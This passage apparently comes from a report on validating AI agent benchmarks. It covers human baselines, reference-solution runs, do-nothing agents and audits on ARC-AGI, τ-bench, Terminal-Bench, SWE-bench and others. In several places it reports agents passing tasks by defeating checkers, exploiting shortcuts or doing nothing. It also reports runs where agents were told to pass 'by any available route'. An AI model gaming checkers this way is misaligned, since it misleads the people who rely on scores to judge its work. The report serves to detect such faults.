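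The robot control programs, by contrast, received scores based on separate trials. The best of those that worked from camera images used GPT-6 Astra and succeeded in 35.0 percent of trials on ten seed tasks and 27.7 percent on their variants. The annotators' success rate per trial on seed tasks was about 43 percent (1 divided by 2.3), so comparing the program's 35 percent with their 100 percent would be misleading. Even the comparison with 43 percent is rough, because the samples differed and the annotators could learn from each failure.

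### Shortcuts and intended solutions

The annotators also answered three questions about each task:

| Question | Seed | Pivot | Trap | Add | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the task free of shortcuts? | 15 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 58 of 60 (96.7%) |
| Is the intended solution feasible? | 15 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 55 of 60 (91.7%) |
| Is the difficulty rating right? | 14 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 53 of 60 (88.3%) |

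In the cube task, for example, reaching into the container to take the cube would be a shortcut that would not show whether the robot could think of pouring.

The AI models that generated each task also wrote its intended solution. Annotators judged that solution infeasible for five tasks but solved them anyway, so they must have found another way. A success rate alone would not have shown this. Passing these tasks may not demonstrate the ability they were designed to test.

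The answers about shortcuts are weaker evidence than the successful trials. One success proves that a solution exists, but a person who sees no shortcut may have overlooked one that a program might find by practising thousands of odd movements. Lin and colleagues also don't specify whether their scoring programs or the annotators decided when a trial had succeeded. If the annotators decided, the study didn't test the scoring programs.

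### One Windows user without help

An earlier benchmark, *Windows AgentArena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), set unusually strict conditions for its human participant. It tested agents on 154 Windows tasks, about two-thirds of them adapted from OSWorld. For comparison, one casual Windows user had to decide whether each task was possible and then attempt it without help from other people or the internet, and without feedback on how well they were doing. This person scored 74.5 percent, and the best agent scored 19.5 percent.

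Bonatti and colleagues report that the participant spent about an hour and a half on the tasks in five sittings. That would average 35 seconds per task, which seems too short, especially since the participant also repeated the failed tasks. If each sitting lasted an hour and a half, the average would be a more plausible three minutes.

After a failure, the researchers showed the participant a correct method and counted the steps in a second attempt, which didn't change the score. Since the failed tasks had known solutions, many of the failures probably came from not knowing the software. The lowest score, 42.8 percent, was for the video player VLC, where tasks include things most people would look up, such as hiding the bottom toolbar and changing the colour of the volume slider.

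Because internet help was banned, the score measures what one person already knew. That is reasonable to measure, but it is a poor test of whether a task can be solved. The agents had a web browser and could in principle have searched for instructions. Their models' training data probably also included help pages about VLC, so banning searches affects a person more than it would affect an agent.

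### How the conditions compare

The four papers give much more detail about some conditions than others:

| Performer | What they see and use | Time limit | Attempts per task | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDS, people | Live websites and "the same" tools as agents | 30 minutes | Not reported | Not reported |
| WebDS, agents | Page text or screenshots; Python for some | Not reported | Not reported | Some searched the web |
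| OmniSmartHome, people | A purpose-built interface | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| OmniSmartHome, agents | Image or video, sound and device commands | Not reported | Not reported | Device documentation |
| RoboWits, people | Remote control of the arms; view not reported | Two minutes per trial | Repeated trials allowed | Not reported |
| RoboWits, agents | Mostly three cameras and the arms' positions | Not reported | Averaged over 5 to 50 trials for most | 50 demonstrations for some |
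| Windows AgentArena, person | A Windows desktop | Not reported | One scored | Banned |
| Windows AgentArena, agents | Labelled screenshots, mouse commands and code | A maximum number of steps | Not reported | A web browser |

Even identical limits can affect people and agents differently. A person may need most of the 30 minutes to read a long report that a program can process in seconds. An agent may use up its step limit by scrolling, which a person hardly notices doing.

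### A solution the agent can carry out

When people have a richer interface than the agent, their success shows that a task can be done, but not that the agent's interface allows it. On real websites, BrowserUse's standard method of listing clickable elements often missed important links, so Hsu and colleagues replaced it before running their tests. A person would have seen and clicked those links, so even a human score of 100 percent wouldn't have exposed the problem.

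Bonatti and colleagues describe a similar case. An agent had to increase a browser's font size and correctly worked out that it should move a slider, but the software that labelled on-screen elements didn't identify the slider as movable. The agent could also move the mouse to any position, so the task may have been possible, but it was much harder than dragging a slider by hand. Better labels generally helped. With Windows' own list of screen elements added to its input, the best agent's score rose from 12.5 to 19.5 percent.

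Lin and colleagues measured how much success can depend on how a robot's actions are carried out. They gave GPT-4o the exact positions of the objects and let it choose the actions. It succeeded on 60.8 percent of trials on the ten seed tasks when every action was assumed to work perfectly, but on 7.0 percent when a hand-written program had to move the arms. If a person only chose the actions, their success would likewise show that the plan made sense, but not that the robot could carry it out. The annotators provided more convincing evidence because they had to operate the robot's arms by remote control, though they may have had a better view than its three cameras provide.

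The most direct test would be to have a person use the agent's interface, for example by reading an accessibility tree and typing commands. Success would show that the task can be done through that interface, but failure would mean little, because most people find such text much harder to use than a normal screen. For the same reason, it may be fairer to compare people's abilities with agents' by letting each use the interface that suits them.

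Builders could instead check solvability by writing a script that completes each task using only the agent's commands. This would show that the necessary actions are available, but someone would still need to check that the agent can access the information the script relies on, such as a button's position or a file's name.

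## ARC-AGI: tasks kept only if people solved them

Most of the human trials described so far measured how well people did on a benchmark's tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, instead uses human trials to choose tasks, and generally drops any that fewer than two people solve. This filtering is strong evidence that the remaining tasks can be solved, but it also makes the foundation's best-known claim, that humans can solve 100 percent of the tasks, easy to misread.

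### The two-person rule in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning with visual puzzles and doesn't involve acting in an environment. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to one or more new grids. People and AI systems both get two attempts.

For the previous version, ARC-AGI-1, the foundation had little human data. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the private puzzles, scored 97 and 98 percent, and together solved every one. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial for the new version. In supervised 90-minute sessions, 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and solved 62 percent. Some puzzles have several test grids, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) counts 1,417 puzzles, each attempted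 by nine or ten people on average.

A puzzle advanced only if at least two people independently solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. Under this rule alone, a puzzle with two test grids could advance even if nobody solved the second. But Chollet and colleagues also report that every puzzle in the three 120-puzzle evaluation sets was completed by two independent testers. People did not test the whole training set, so the rule does not cover all of it.

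A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated*, estimates from a chart in the paper that over 300 puzzles had fewer than two solvers. That would be more than a fifth of those tested.

### The average score and the share of tasks solved

In an invented example, five people attempt six puzzles, and the builder keeps those that at least two people solve:

| Puzzle | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Ema | Solvers | Kept |
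|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | 1 | No |

At least two people solved each of the five remaining puzzles, so the builder can truthfully say that humans solved 100 percent of them. But only 12 of the 25 attempts at these puzzles succeeded (48 percent), and nobody solved more than three.

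The 100 percent figure shows whether the puzzles can be solved. One pass is enough to show that a puzzle is solvable, so puzzle 6 was solvable too. Requiring a second solver protects against flukes and removes puzzles that hardly anyone can do. The 48 percent figure estimates how well a typical person would do, so an AI system's score should be compared with that figure.

The share of puzzles with at least one solver and the average score differ just as widely in real trials. In *H-ARC* (2024), an independent study of ARC-AGI-1, about ten people recruited online attempted each puzzle, and 98.8 percent of the puzzles had at least one solver. Participants averaged 76 percent on the training puzzles and 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles, according to the LessWrong post.

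ARC Prize's launch announcement for ARC-AGI-2 (2025) lists scores of 100 percent for a panel of "at least 2 humans" and 60 percent for the average person. Chollet and colleagues report an average of 75 percent per puzzle, but the LessWrong post argues that easy training puzzles raise this figure. The post estimates that people averaged 53 percent or less on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to score commercial models.

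The post suggests that the average may be so low because the puzzles are hard, or because some have several equally good answers, so that passing depends on luck. ARC Prize acknowledged in its announcement that some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous and need two guesses. But it lists a score of 95.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026, which would be 115 of 120 puzzles. A system could hardly score that high if many puzzles had more reasonable answers than two guesses can cover. Most human failures were therefore probably on sound puzzles that people found hard.

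### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, does test agents. Its 135 environments are turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player presses keys or clicks on cells, depending on the game, but is not told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

Human trials are especially useful for games in which working out the goal is part of the ability being tested. An instruction that leaves people guessing is a fault in WebArena, but not necessarily in these games. A game is still broken if nobody can work out its goal, and its developers can't easily notice this because they already know the answer.

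According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. Each person had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game they tried, but could restart the current level. The recorded attempts average only seven per game, perhaps because the foundation excluded people who rushed through the games and didn't count very short plays.

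About a third of the candidates made it into the benchmark. The other 279 did not necessarily fail the human trial. Developers revised games that people couldn't finish, so some of them may be earlier versions of games that were later accepted. The foundation also wanted each game to be different from the rest.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. These add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. The private games are harder, so their completion rate is probably lower.

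With ten players and a threshold of two, some games will qualify or fail by luck. If one person in ten can finish a game, it has a 26 percent chance of qualifying. If three in ten can, it has a 15 percent chance of being dropped. A game that qualifies by luck is still solvable, because two people finished it, but it hardly meets the foundation's stated standard of "easy for humans".

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that people can finish the public games. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played and collected 144 completed runs covering all 25 games. Participants first had to beat a practice game, and the dataset leaves out unsuccessful runs, so it supports the claim that people can solve the games but can't be used to calculate an average success rate.

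The foundation also used programs to look for problems that people were unlikely to find. The programs played at random for up to a million steps, and the foundation rejected any level, except introductory ones, that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

### Scoring by the number of actions

If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and an agent finishes it in *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)², up to 115 percent. An agent that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more, and an agent can't make up for an unfinished level by being fast on the others.

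The baseline was originally the second-best player's number of actions. ARC Prize found that one lucky early choice could set a baseline that later players could not match, so in April 2026 it switched to the median player. The median includes only people who completed the level, so for the last level of the game that two of 14 players finished, it is based on two people.

At launch, the foundation contrasted humans, who could solve 100 percent of the games, with frontier models, which scored below 1 percent. The news site The Decoder pointed out that these figures are on different scales. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the models' figure measures efficiency. An agent that finished every game with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25 percent.

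OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the efficiency scale. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum critic momom2 puts the average between 40 and 80 percent and calls the foundation's comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its method to get a striking result. The criticism of the comparison is fair, but the games are still solvable, since two people finished each one. The models of March 2026 were also far behind the average person on either estimate.

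### What people and models see

ARC Prize states that people and AI received "identical information", including the same short prompt and list of available actions. But people saw a coloured picture, while the models received each frame as text. People also remembered their earlier thinking, whereas OpenAI found that the official setup discarded its model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

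The format of a task can also affect a model's performance. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the first level of one game as a grid of numbers and used between 200 and 300 actions without finishing. With an image of the same grid, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, compared with about ten for people. This was a single trial on one level, so it shows only that the format can make a large difference.

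However, the text format does not make the games impossible. In the foundation's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one game with the standard setup but 97.1 percent with a setup that Duke University researchers built for ARC-AGI-3. On another game, it scored zero with both setups.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, every model uses the same minimal interface and has to keep its own notes. The adapted setup uses features that the model's developer provides for preserving reasoning between moves and summarising long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports most of the later ones:

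| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's list of results doesn't name the setup for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7 percent, but the score is too high to come from the standard one.)

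Scores rose very quickly within each column, but comparing scores across columns exaggerates the progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models had used different setups.

The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapted setup is closer to the conditions of the human trial, because people also kept their train of thought from one move to the next. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

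GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100 percent is also better evidence than the human trial that agents can solve the games. A model can reach 100 percent only by finishing every level, so the score showed that an agent can complete all the games in the test set through an interface available to agents. In March, when every frontier model scored close to zero with the standard setup, the human trial was the main evidence that the games could be finished.

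### The cost of testing every task

ARC-AGI-3's participants received at least $115 for a session, plus $5 for each game they finished. For 486 people, the session fees come to about $56,000, or a little over $400 per game, not including the testing centre or the developers' time. The fees are still modest compared with the cost of testing agents, since GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, about a third as much.

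The time needed for human testing would rise quickly with longer tasks. Most ARC-AGI-3 games take people only a few minutes, so each person could try about nine in a session. Having ten people attempt every task in OSWorld 2.0 would take well over a thousand hours.

### The bias of keeping what people can do

The two-person rule removes sound but very hard tasks along with faulty ones. The payment scheme probably made this worse because, according to the LessWrong post, people who had 90 minutes and were paid $5 per solution earned more by abandoning a hard puzzle than by persisting. ARC Prize kept the rejected ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a possible harder benchmark, where agents' solutions could show which puzzles are sound.

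The selection also widens the gap between people and AI. In the invented example, people passed 43 percent of attempts on all six puzzles but 48 percent on the five that the builder kept. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation also removed from the evaluation sets puzzles that programs had solved in a 2020 competition. It therefore favoured puzzles that people could solve and computers could not, which is reasonable for a benchmark meant to expose AI's weaknesses. But the gap on those puzzles is weak evidence of how people and AI compare on reasoning tasks in general.

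The two-person rule also doesn't remove faults that people can work around. Chollet and colleagues found wrong cells in the example grids of a few ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. People had ignored the errors and solved the puzzles, so they passed the human test, and the foundation had to correct the grids separately.

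## τ-bench and Terminal-Bench: faults that human success does not reveal

The people who solved ARC-AGI-2's puzzles despite the wrong cells could see the errors, but someone who does a task correctly may never encounter its fault. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. A person who handled the same requests correctly would also pass and notice nothing wrong.

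### Tasks that need no work

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written policy, and looks up or changes records with database commands. To pass, it must leave the database exactly as the correct actions would leave it, and its messages must contain any required text. In one task, a customer returns a water bottle and wants to know how much money two options would save. The agent passes if it records that return and makes no other change, and its messages include "54.04" and "41.64".

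In some τ-bench tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the database should end up unchanged, and the checker might not require the agent to say anything in particular. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent that stops immediately also leaves the database unchanged. Such an agent passes 38 percent of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6 percent of the retail tasks.

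On the airline tasks, that beats the 35.2 percent that Yao and colleagues reported for their best agent, which used GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed only 10.8 percent, or five to six tasks on average, so it must have failed at least 13 of the 19 tasks that require no action. It probably changed bookings it should have left alone. These tasks therefore measure whether an active agent can avoid making changes it shouldn't. But a pass doesn't distinguish an agent that looked up the ticket and applied the rule from one that did nothing.

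Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability, the chance that an agent passes the same task in all *k* attempts. GPT-4o passed more than 60 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but had a less than 25 percent chance of passing a task eight times in a row. The do-nothing agent scores 38 percent on the airline tasks for any *k*, because it always behaves the same way.

Zhu and colleagues tried a second trivial agent, which sends the customer all the data it has. It passes 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the shop tasks, because the required text is sometimes as short as "4".

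### Why a human trial would miss them

Yao and colleagues reported no human baseline. In a human trial, a careful participant who received the request about the non-refundable ticket would look up the booking, read the rule and refuse. The database would stay the same, so the participant would pass. People could therefore score perfectly on the airline tasks even though an agent can pass 19 of them by doing nothing.

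WebArena has the same fault, even though it had a human trial. The graduate students passed all seven infeasible tasks in their sample. Zhu and colleagues later found that an agent that does nothing passes about 4.4 percent of the benchmark. This happens because the language model that judges replies accepts an empty one when the expected answer is "N/A".

The validation of τ-bench missed the problem for a related reason. Yao and colleagues ran an agent on each task and revised the customer's script until they saw no ambiguity. They then ran every shop task more than 40 times and examined those with zero or low success. This is a good way to find tasks that agents fail for the wrong reason, but it misses tasks that are too easy to pass, because those have high success rates. They did warn that a pass might not prove success, since an agent could issue a return without the customer's confirmation,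 which breaks the policy but produces the right database.

A human trial could have found other faults in the airline tasks. Princeton HAL now bases its main results on 26 of the 50. It removed tasks with wrong passenger details in the answer, ambiguous descriptions, or dates already in the past. Some reference answers also included cancellations that the policy forbids. A person who followed the policy would have failed those tasks, and anyone who reviewed the failure could have found the mistake. HAL doesn't list passing without any work as a reason for removal, so the remaining 26 may still include tasks that an agent can pass that way.

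A do-nothing run takes almost no effort and changes how to interpret the other scores. Suppose an agent passes 35 of the 50 airline tasks, or 70 percent. If those include all 19 that require no action, it passed only 16 of the other 31, or 52 percent. Builders can repair such tasks by requiring information that can be learned only by investigating. VisualWebArena does this by requiring an explanation of why a task is impossible.

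### 125 tasks that no agent passed

When every agent fails a task, the task may be too hard for current agents, or it may not work. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined this problem in the records of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line work to which outside authors submit tasks. The records cover 639 tasks and 28,801 runs: 21,219 ordinary agent runs, 1,605 runs of reference solutions, 1,309 empty submissions, and 4,668 runs in which an agent was told to pass by any available route.

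For 125 tasks, no agent had an honest pass, meaning a pass in an ordinary run. The researchers applied a series of tests to each of these tasks and classified it by the first one that matched:

| Order | Test | Group | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference solution fails | Broken reference solution or checker | 14 |
| 2 | Infrastructure problems cause at least half of the ordinary failures | Limited by infrastructure | 8 |
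| 3 | Saved evidence shows a way to pass by defeating the checker | Passable only by an exploit | 4 |
| 4 | At least one run of the reference solution exists, and all such runs passed | Certified unsolved candidate | 78 |
| 5 | None of the above | Uncertified solvability | 21 |

Agents scored zero on two tasks under very different circumstances. On iron-codex, they failed all 33 attempts, half of which used more than 275,000 output tokens. The reference solution passed, so the task is a certified candidate. On pipeline-tied-weights, infrastructure failures ended all 18 attempts before the agents had done any substantial work.

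Of the 47 tasks outside the certified group, 21 have uncertified solvability, which means there is too little evidence to tell whether they can be solved, and some may be sound. The 38 percent that failed to qualify is not an error rate for a released benchmark, because the records include proposals that reviewers rejected.

The order of the tests affects the counts. A task with a broken reference solution and an unreliable server appears only in the first group, so more than eight tasks may have had serious infrastructure problems. The test for exploits requires a saved file or similar evidence that a run defeated the intended check, and a suspicious gap between honest and dishonest runs isn't enough. Some of the 78 certified tasks may therefore have undocumented exploits.

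For 53 of the 78 tasks, the only evidence of solvability is one successful run of the reference solution. If certification required two successful runs, only 25 tasks would qualify. The threshold for infrastructure problems matters much less, since nearby values would change the classification of only one to three tasks.

A human trial would be especially useful for the 21 uncertified tasks, because one honest pass would show that a task can be done. For the 78 certified tasks, a pass by someone who hadn't seen the reference solution would be new evidence that the instruction is sufficient. A human trial would reveal little about the eight tasks with infrastructure problems, since a person who can't reach the server will fail just as the agents do.

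Success rates are also a poor guide to faults in the tasks that Terminal-Bench's reviewers rejected. Agents passed 17 percent of attempts on average when the reason for rejection was an ambiguous instruction, and 18 percent when the task was broken or gave inconsistent results. A sound but difficult task could easily have the same rate. When the reason was a checker that agents could cheat, the honest success rate was 41 percent, which would not arouse suspicion. (A language model assigned these reasons from the review discussions, so individual labels may be wrong.)

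### What a reference solution proves

A passing reference solution shows that the environment works and that the checker accepts at least one route to the goal. Rerunning it takes little effort. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of repairing faulty software services, reruns the reference solution and a do-nothing agent on each task in every experiment. The reference solution has to score 1 and the do-nothing agent 0, so a checker that has stopped working should show up before anyone blames the agents.

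But the reference solution's author usually knows how the checker works, and often wrote it. In the invented library task, the author's script would renew the books on the loans page, so it would pass even though the checker misses renewals made elsewhere. Passing also wouldn't show that "this week" is clear, because the author already knows which three books to renew.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, shows that tasks can have serious faults even when people have solved them. Every task has a fix written by the project's own programmers, and three experts reviewed each task before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults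 in 82 of them (59.4 percent). These tasks were chosen because a model struggled with them, so the rate does not describe the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16 percent of it.

One of these tasks is to make a diagram tool show the types of a program's variables. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which does not appear in the instruction. The original fix contains that function and passes, but a programmer who solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests begin. Another task describes one bug, but its tests cover three, because the original programmer had fixed all three together.

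A person who attempted these tasks from the instruction alone would probably have failed and seen why from the error message. The expert reviewers read the tasks and tests but did not work from the instruction alone. The same distinction matters for *TerminalWorld* (2026), which reports "human verification" for part of its tasks. Its annotators run the reference solution step by step and repair the environment where needed. This is useful, but it does not require anyone to figure out the task from its instruction.

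An agent's pass, like the author's, can be misleading because it may rely on information that isn't in the instruction. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter that the instruction doesn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's later release history.

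Reference solutions also leave most of an environment unexplored. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the descriptions of tools in four benchmarks with the tools' actual behavior. τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, has a tool that adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, the tool checks that the line is active, but the code for that check is disabled. An agent can therefore add 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and bill the customer $80. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this fault, so repeating all of them would not expose it.

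In MedAgentBench, a benchmark that simulates health records, the tool returns a success message for each change, but the records stay the same. The MedAgentBench paper documents this simplification, but the agent doesn't see that note. The checker inspects the request and accepts the tool's message as evidence that the change was made. A person and a reference solution would both pass by sending the right request, and only someone who looked at the records afterwards would notice that they hadn't changed.

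### Seven broken tasks among 150 failures

Builders can also look for faults in attempts that agents have already made. Dong and colleagues, whose study of 150 recorded failures found 15.3 percent of the verdicts wrong, took 57 attempts from OSWorld, 24 from the office benchmark WorkArena, and 23 each from WebArena, VisualWebArena and AssistantBench, which poses questions about the live web. The wrong verdicts had different causes on different benchmarks:

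| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

OSWorld's checkers mostly rejected valid alternative solutions, while WebArena's rejected acceptable answers. Five of the seven broken tasks came from AssistantBench, where search engines had stopped working or CAPTCHAs blocked the agent.

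The seven broken tasks make up 4.7 percent of the recorded failures, but the share of all tasks that are broken is probably lower, because agents nearly always fail broken tasks. If agents pass half of the sound tasks, only 2.4 percent of all tasks would be broken.

The review also required judgement. On the 104 attempts that both models and both groups of people labelled, the share of verdicts each considered wrong ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 percent. Without screenshots, one model found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. A human trial that saves only the final verdict would be just as hard to review.

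Dong and colleagues advise builders to replay a stratified sample of tasks before release, with some from each part of the benchmark, such as each website or application, to confirm that the tasks can be solved as shipped. The sample should be stratified because faults are concentrated in some parts of the benchmark, as the table shows, and a sample drawn mostly from WorkArena might have found none.

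Such a sample can show that a benchmark has a problem without finding most of the faulty tasks. Suppose that 15 of 300 tasks are broken and the builders replay 30 at random. They have about a four in five chance of finding at least one broken task, but on average they will find only one or two. If they repair those and stop, 13 or 14 broken tasks will remain. Replaying tasks before release can't catch a CAPTCHA that a website adds a year later. Dong and colleagues therefore also recommend keeping matched versions of tasks, environments and checkers, and retiring tasks that have gone out of date.

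### Reviewing passes as well as failures

Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their method would not have found τ-bench's 19 tasks. Reviewers have to examine passes too. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) runs several agents on each task before accepting it, then reviews the transcripts with help from a language model. It sends a task back if an agent found an unintended shortcut, such as a scoring script it could read, or if several answers were reasonable.

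For tasks in a simulated physical world, *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) compares the checker's result with a picture of the scene at the moment the checker gave it. Robot benchmarks often end an attempt as soon as the checker reports success, so a robot can pass while an object is only moving through the right position. A person who looks at the picture can see that the task isn't finished.

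Passing solutions also need review in programming benchmarks, where tests can miss unfinished work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, are broken. In 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, engineers identified the main fault as tests that accept incomplete fixes, while the audit's AI agents put the share at 4.1 percent. Running a reference solution can't reveal this fault, because a complete fix passes both weak and strong tests.

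The checks therefore complement one another, and each finds faults only if someone investigates the surprising results:

| Check | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt by a person who knows only the instruction | Missing information, broken environments, rejection of the person's correct work | Checkers that accept wrong or missing work, ambiguities the person resolves by luck |
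| Run of the reference solution | Broken environments, rejection of the author's own route, later changes that break the task | Missing information, rejection of other valid routes, checkers that accept too much |
| Do-nothing agent | Tasks that pass without any work | Shortcuts that take some effort, impossible tasks |
| Audit of failed runs | False negatives, broken tasks, ambiguous instructions | False positives |
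| Audit of passed runs | Shortcuts, checkers that accept too much | Impossible tasks, shortcuts that no agent has tried |

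## What a human score near ninety percent can establish

A reader who wants to know how many of a benchmark's tasks are faulty usually has only one percentage to go on. Its meaning depends on the trial behind it, and the trials differed widely in their numbers of people, tasks and attempts:

| Trial | People | Tasks attempted | Share of benchmark | Attempts per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
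| WebArena, 2023 study | 5 graduate students | 170 of 812 | 21% | 1 | 78.2% |
| WebArena, sample in the OSWorld study | Students, number not reported | 100 of 812 | 12% | 1 | 88% |
| VisualWebArena | 7 students | 230 of 910 | 25% | 1 | 88.7% |
| VideoWebArena, details in videos | 3 authors | 111 of 400 | 28% | 1 | 73.9% |
| GAIA | Annotators, number not reported | 623 draft questions | All drafts | 2 | 92% on valid questions |
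| OSWorld | Students, number not reported | 369 of 369 | 100% | 1 | 72.4% |
| WebDS | 6 people with data-science experience | Not reported | Not reported | About 3, if split evenly | 90% |
| OmniSmartHome | 2 | 400 of 1,632 | 25% | 1 | 82.3% |
| Windows AgentArena | 1 | 154 of 154 | 100% | 1 scored | 74.5% |
| RoboWits | 3 annotators | 60 of 200 | 30% | About 2, on average | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | 414 candidate games | All candidates | About 10 | 42% on the 25 public games |

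People scored close to 90 percent on WebDS, GAIA, VisualWebArena and the smaller WebArena sample. GAIA's score can't help estimate how many questions were faulty, because Mialon and colleagues left out the questions they had judged invalid. The highest score, RoboWits' 100 percent, is the share of tasks that someone eventually solved, while the lowest, ARC-AGI-3's 42 percent, is the share of attempts that succeeded.

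### Three unknowns in one score

The safest conclusion from a human score of 90 percent is that at least 90 percent of the attempted tasks can be solved, provided every pass was genuine. The share of faulty tasks is harder to estimate.

Call a task faulty if nobody can solve it, if its instruction, starting state and checker don't describe the same goal, or if its checker gives wrong verdicts. Let *b* be the share of tasks that are faulty, *s* the rate at which people pass sound tasks, and *f* the rate at which they pass faulty ones. The human score *h* is then:

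*h* = (1 − *b*)*s* + *bf*

Solving for the share of faulty tasks gives *b* = (*s* − *h*)/(*s* − *f*), as long as *s* and *f* differ. The trial supplies *h*, but *b*, *s* and *f* are all unknown.

Suppose that *h* is 90 percent and that people always fail faulty tasks, so *f* is zero. If they never fail a sound task, 10 percent of the tasks must be faulty. If they fail a tenth of the sound tasks through their own mistakes, none are. So *b* may lie anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. The upper limit rises quickly if people can pass some of the faulty tasks:

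| Pass rate on faulty tasks (*f*) | Share faulty if people pass every sound task | Share faulty if they pass 95% of sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 80% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |

Even more tasks could be faulty at the same score if their checkers pass everyone. If half of the tasks had such a checker, people would still score 90 percent overall by passing 80 percent of the others, so the score sets no useful limit on *b*. An agent that did nothing could pass 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks. If people had passed all of those tasks and scored 90 percent on the whole set, they would have passed 84 percent of the rest, which would not look suspicious.

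Real benchmarks contain several kinds of fault at once. In this invented benchmark of 100 tasks, 28 are faulty and people still score exactly 90 percent:

| Kind of task | Tasks | People pass |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 3 | 0 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 10 | 7 |
| Checker accepts wrong work | 15 | 15 |
| Sound | 72 | 68 |
| All | 100 | 90 |

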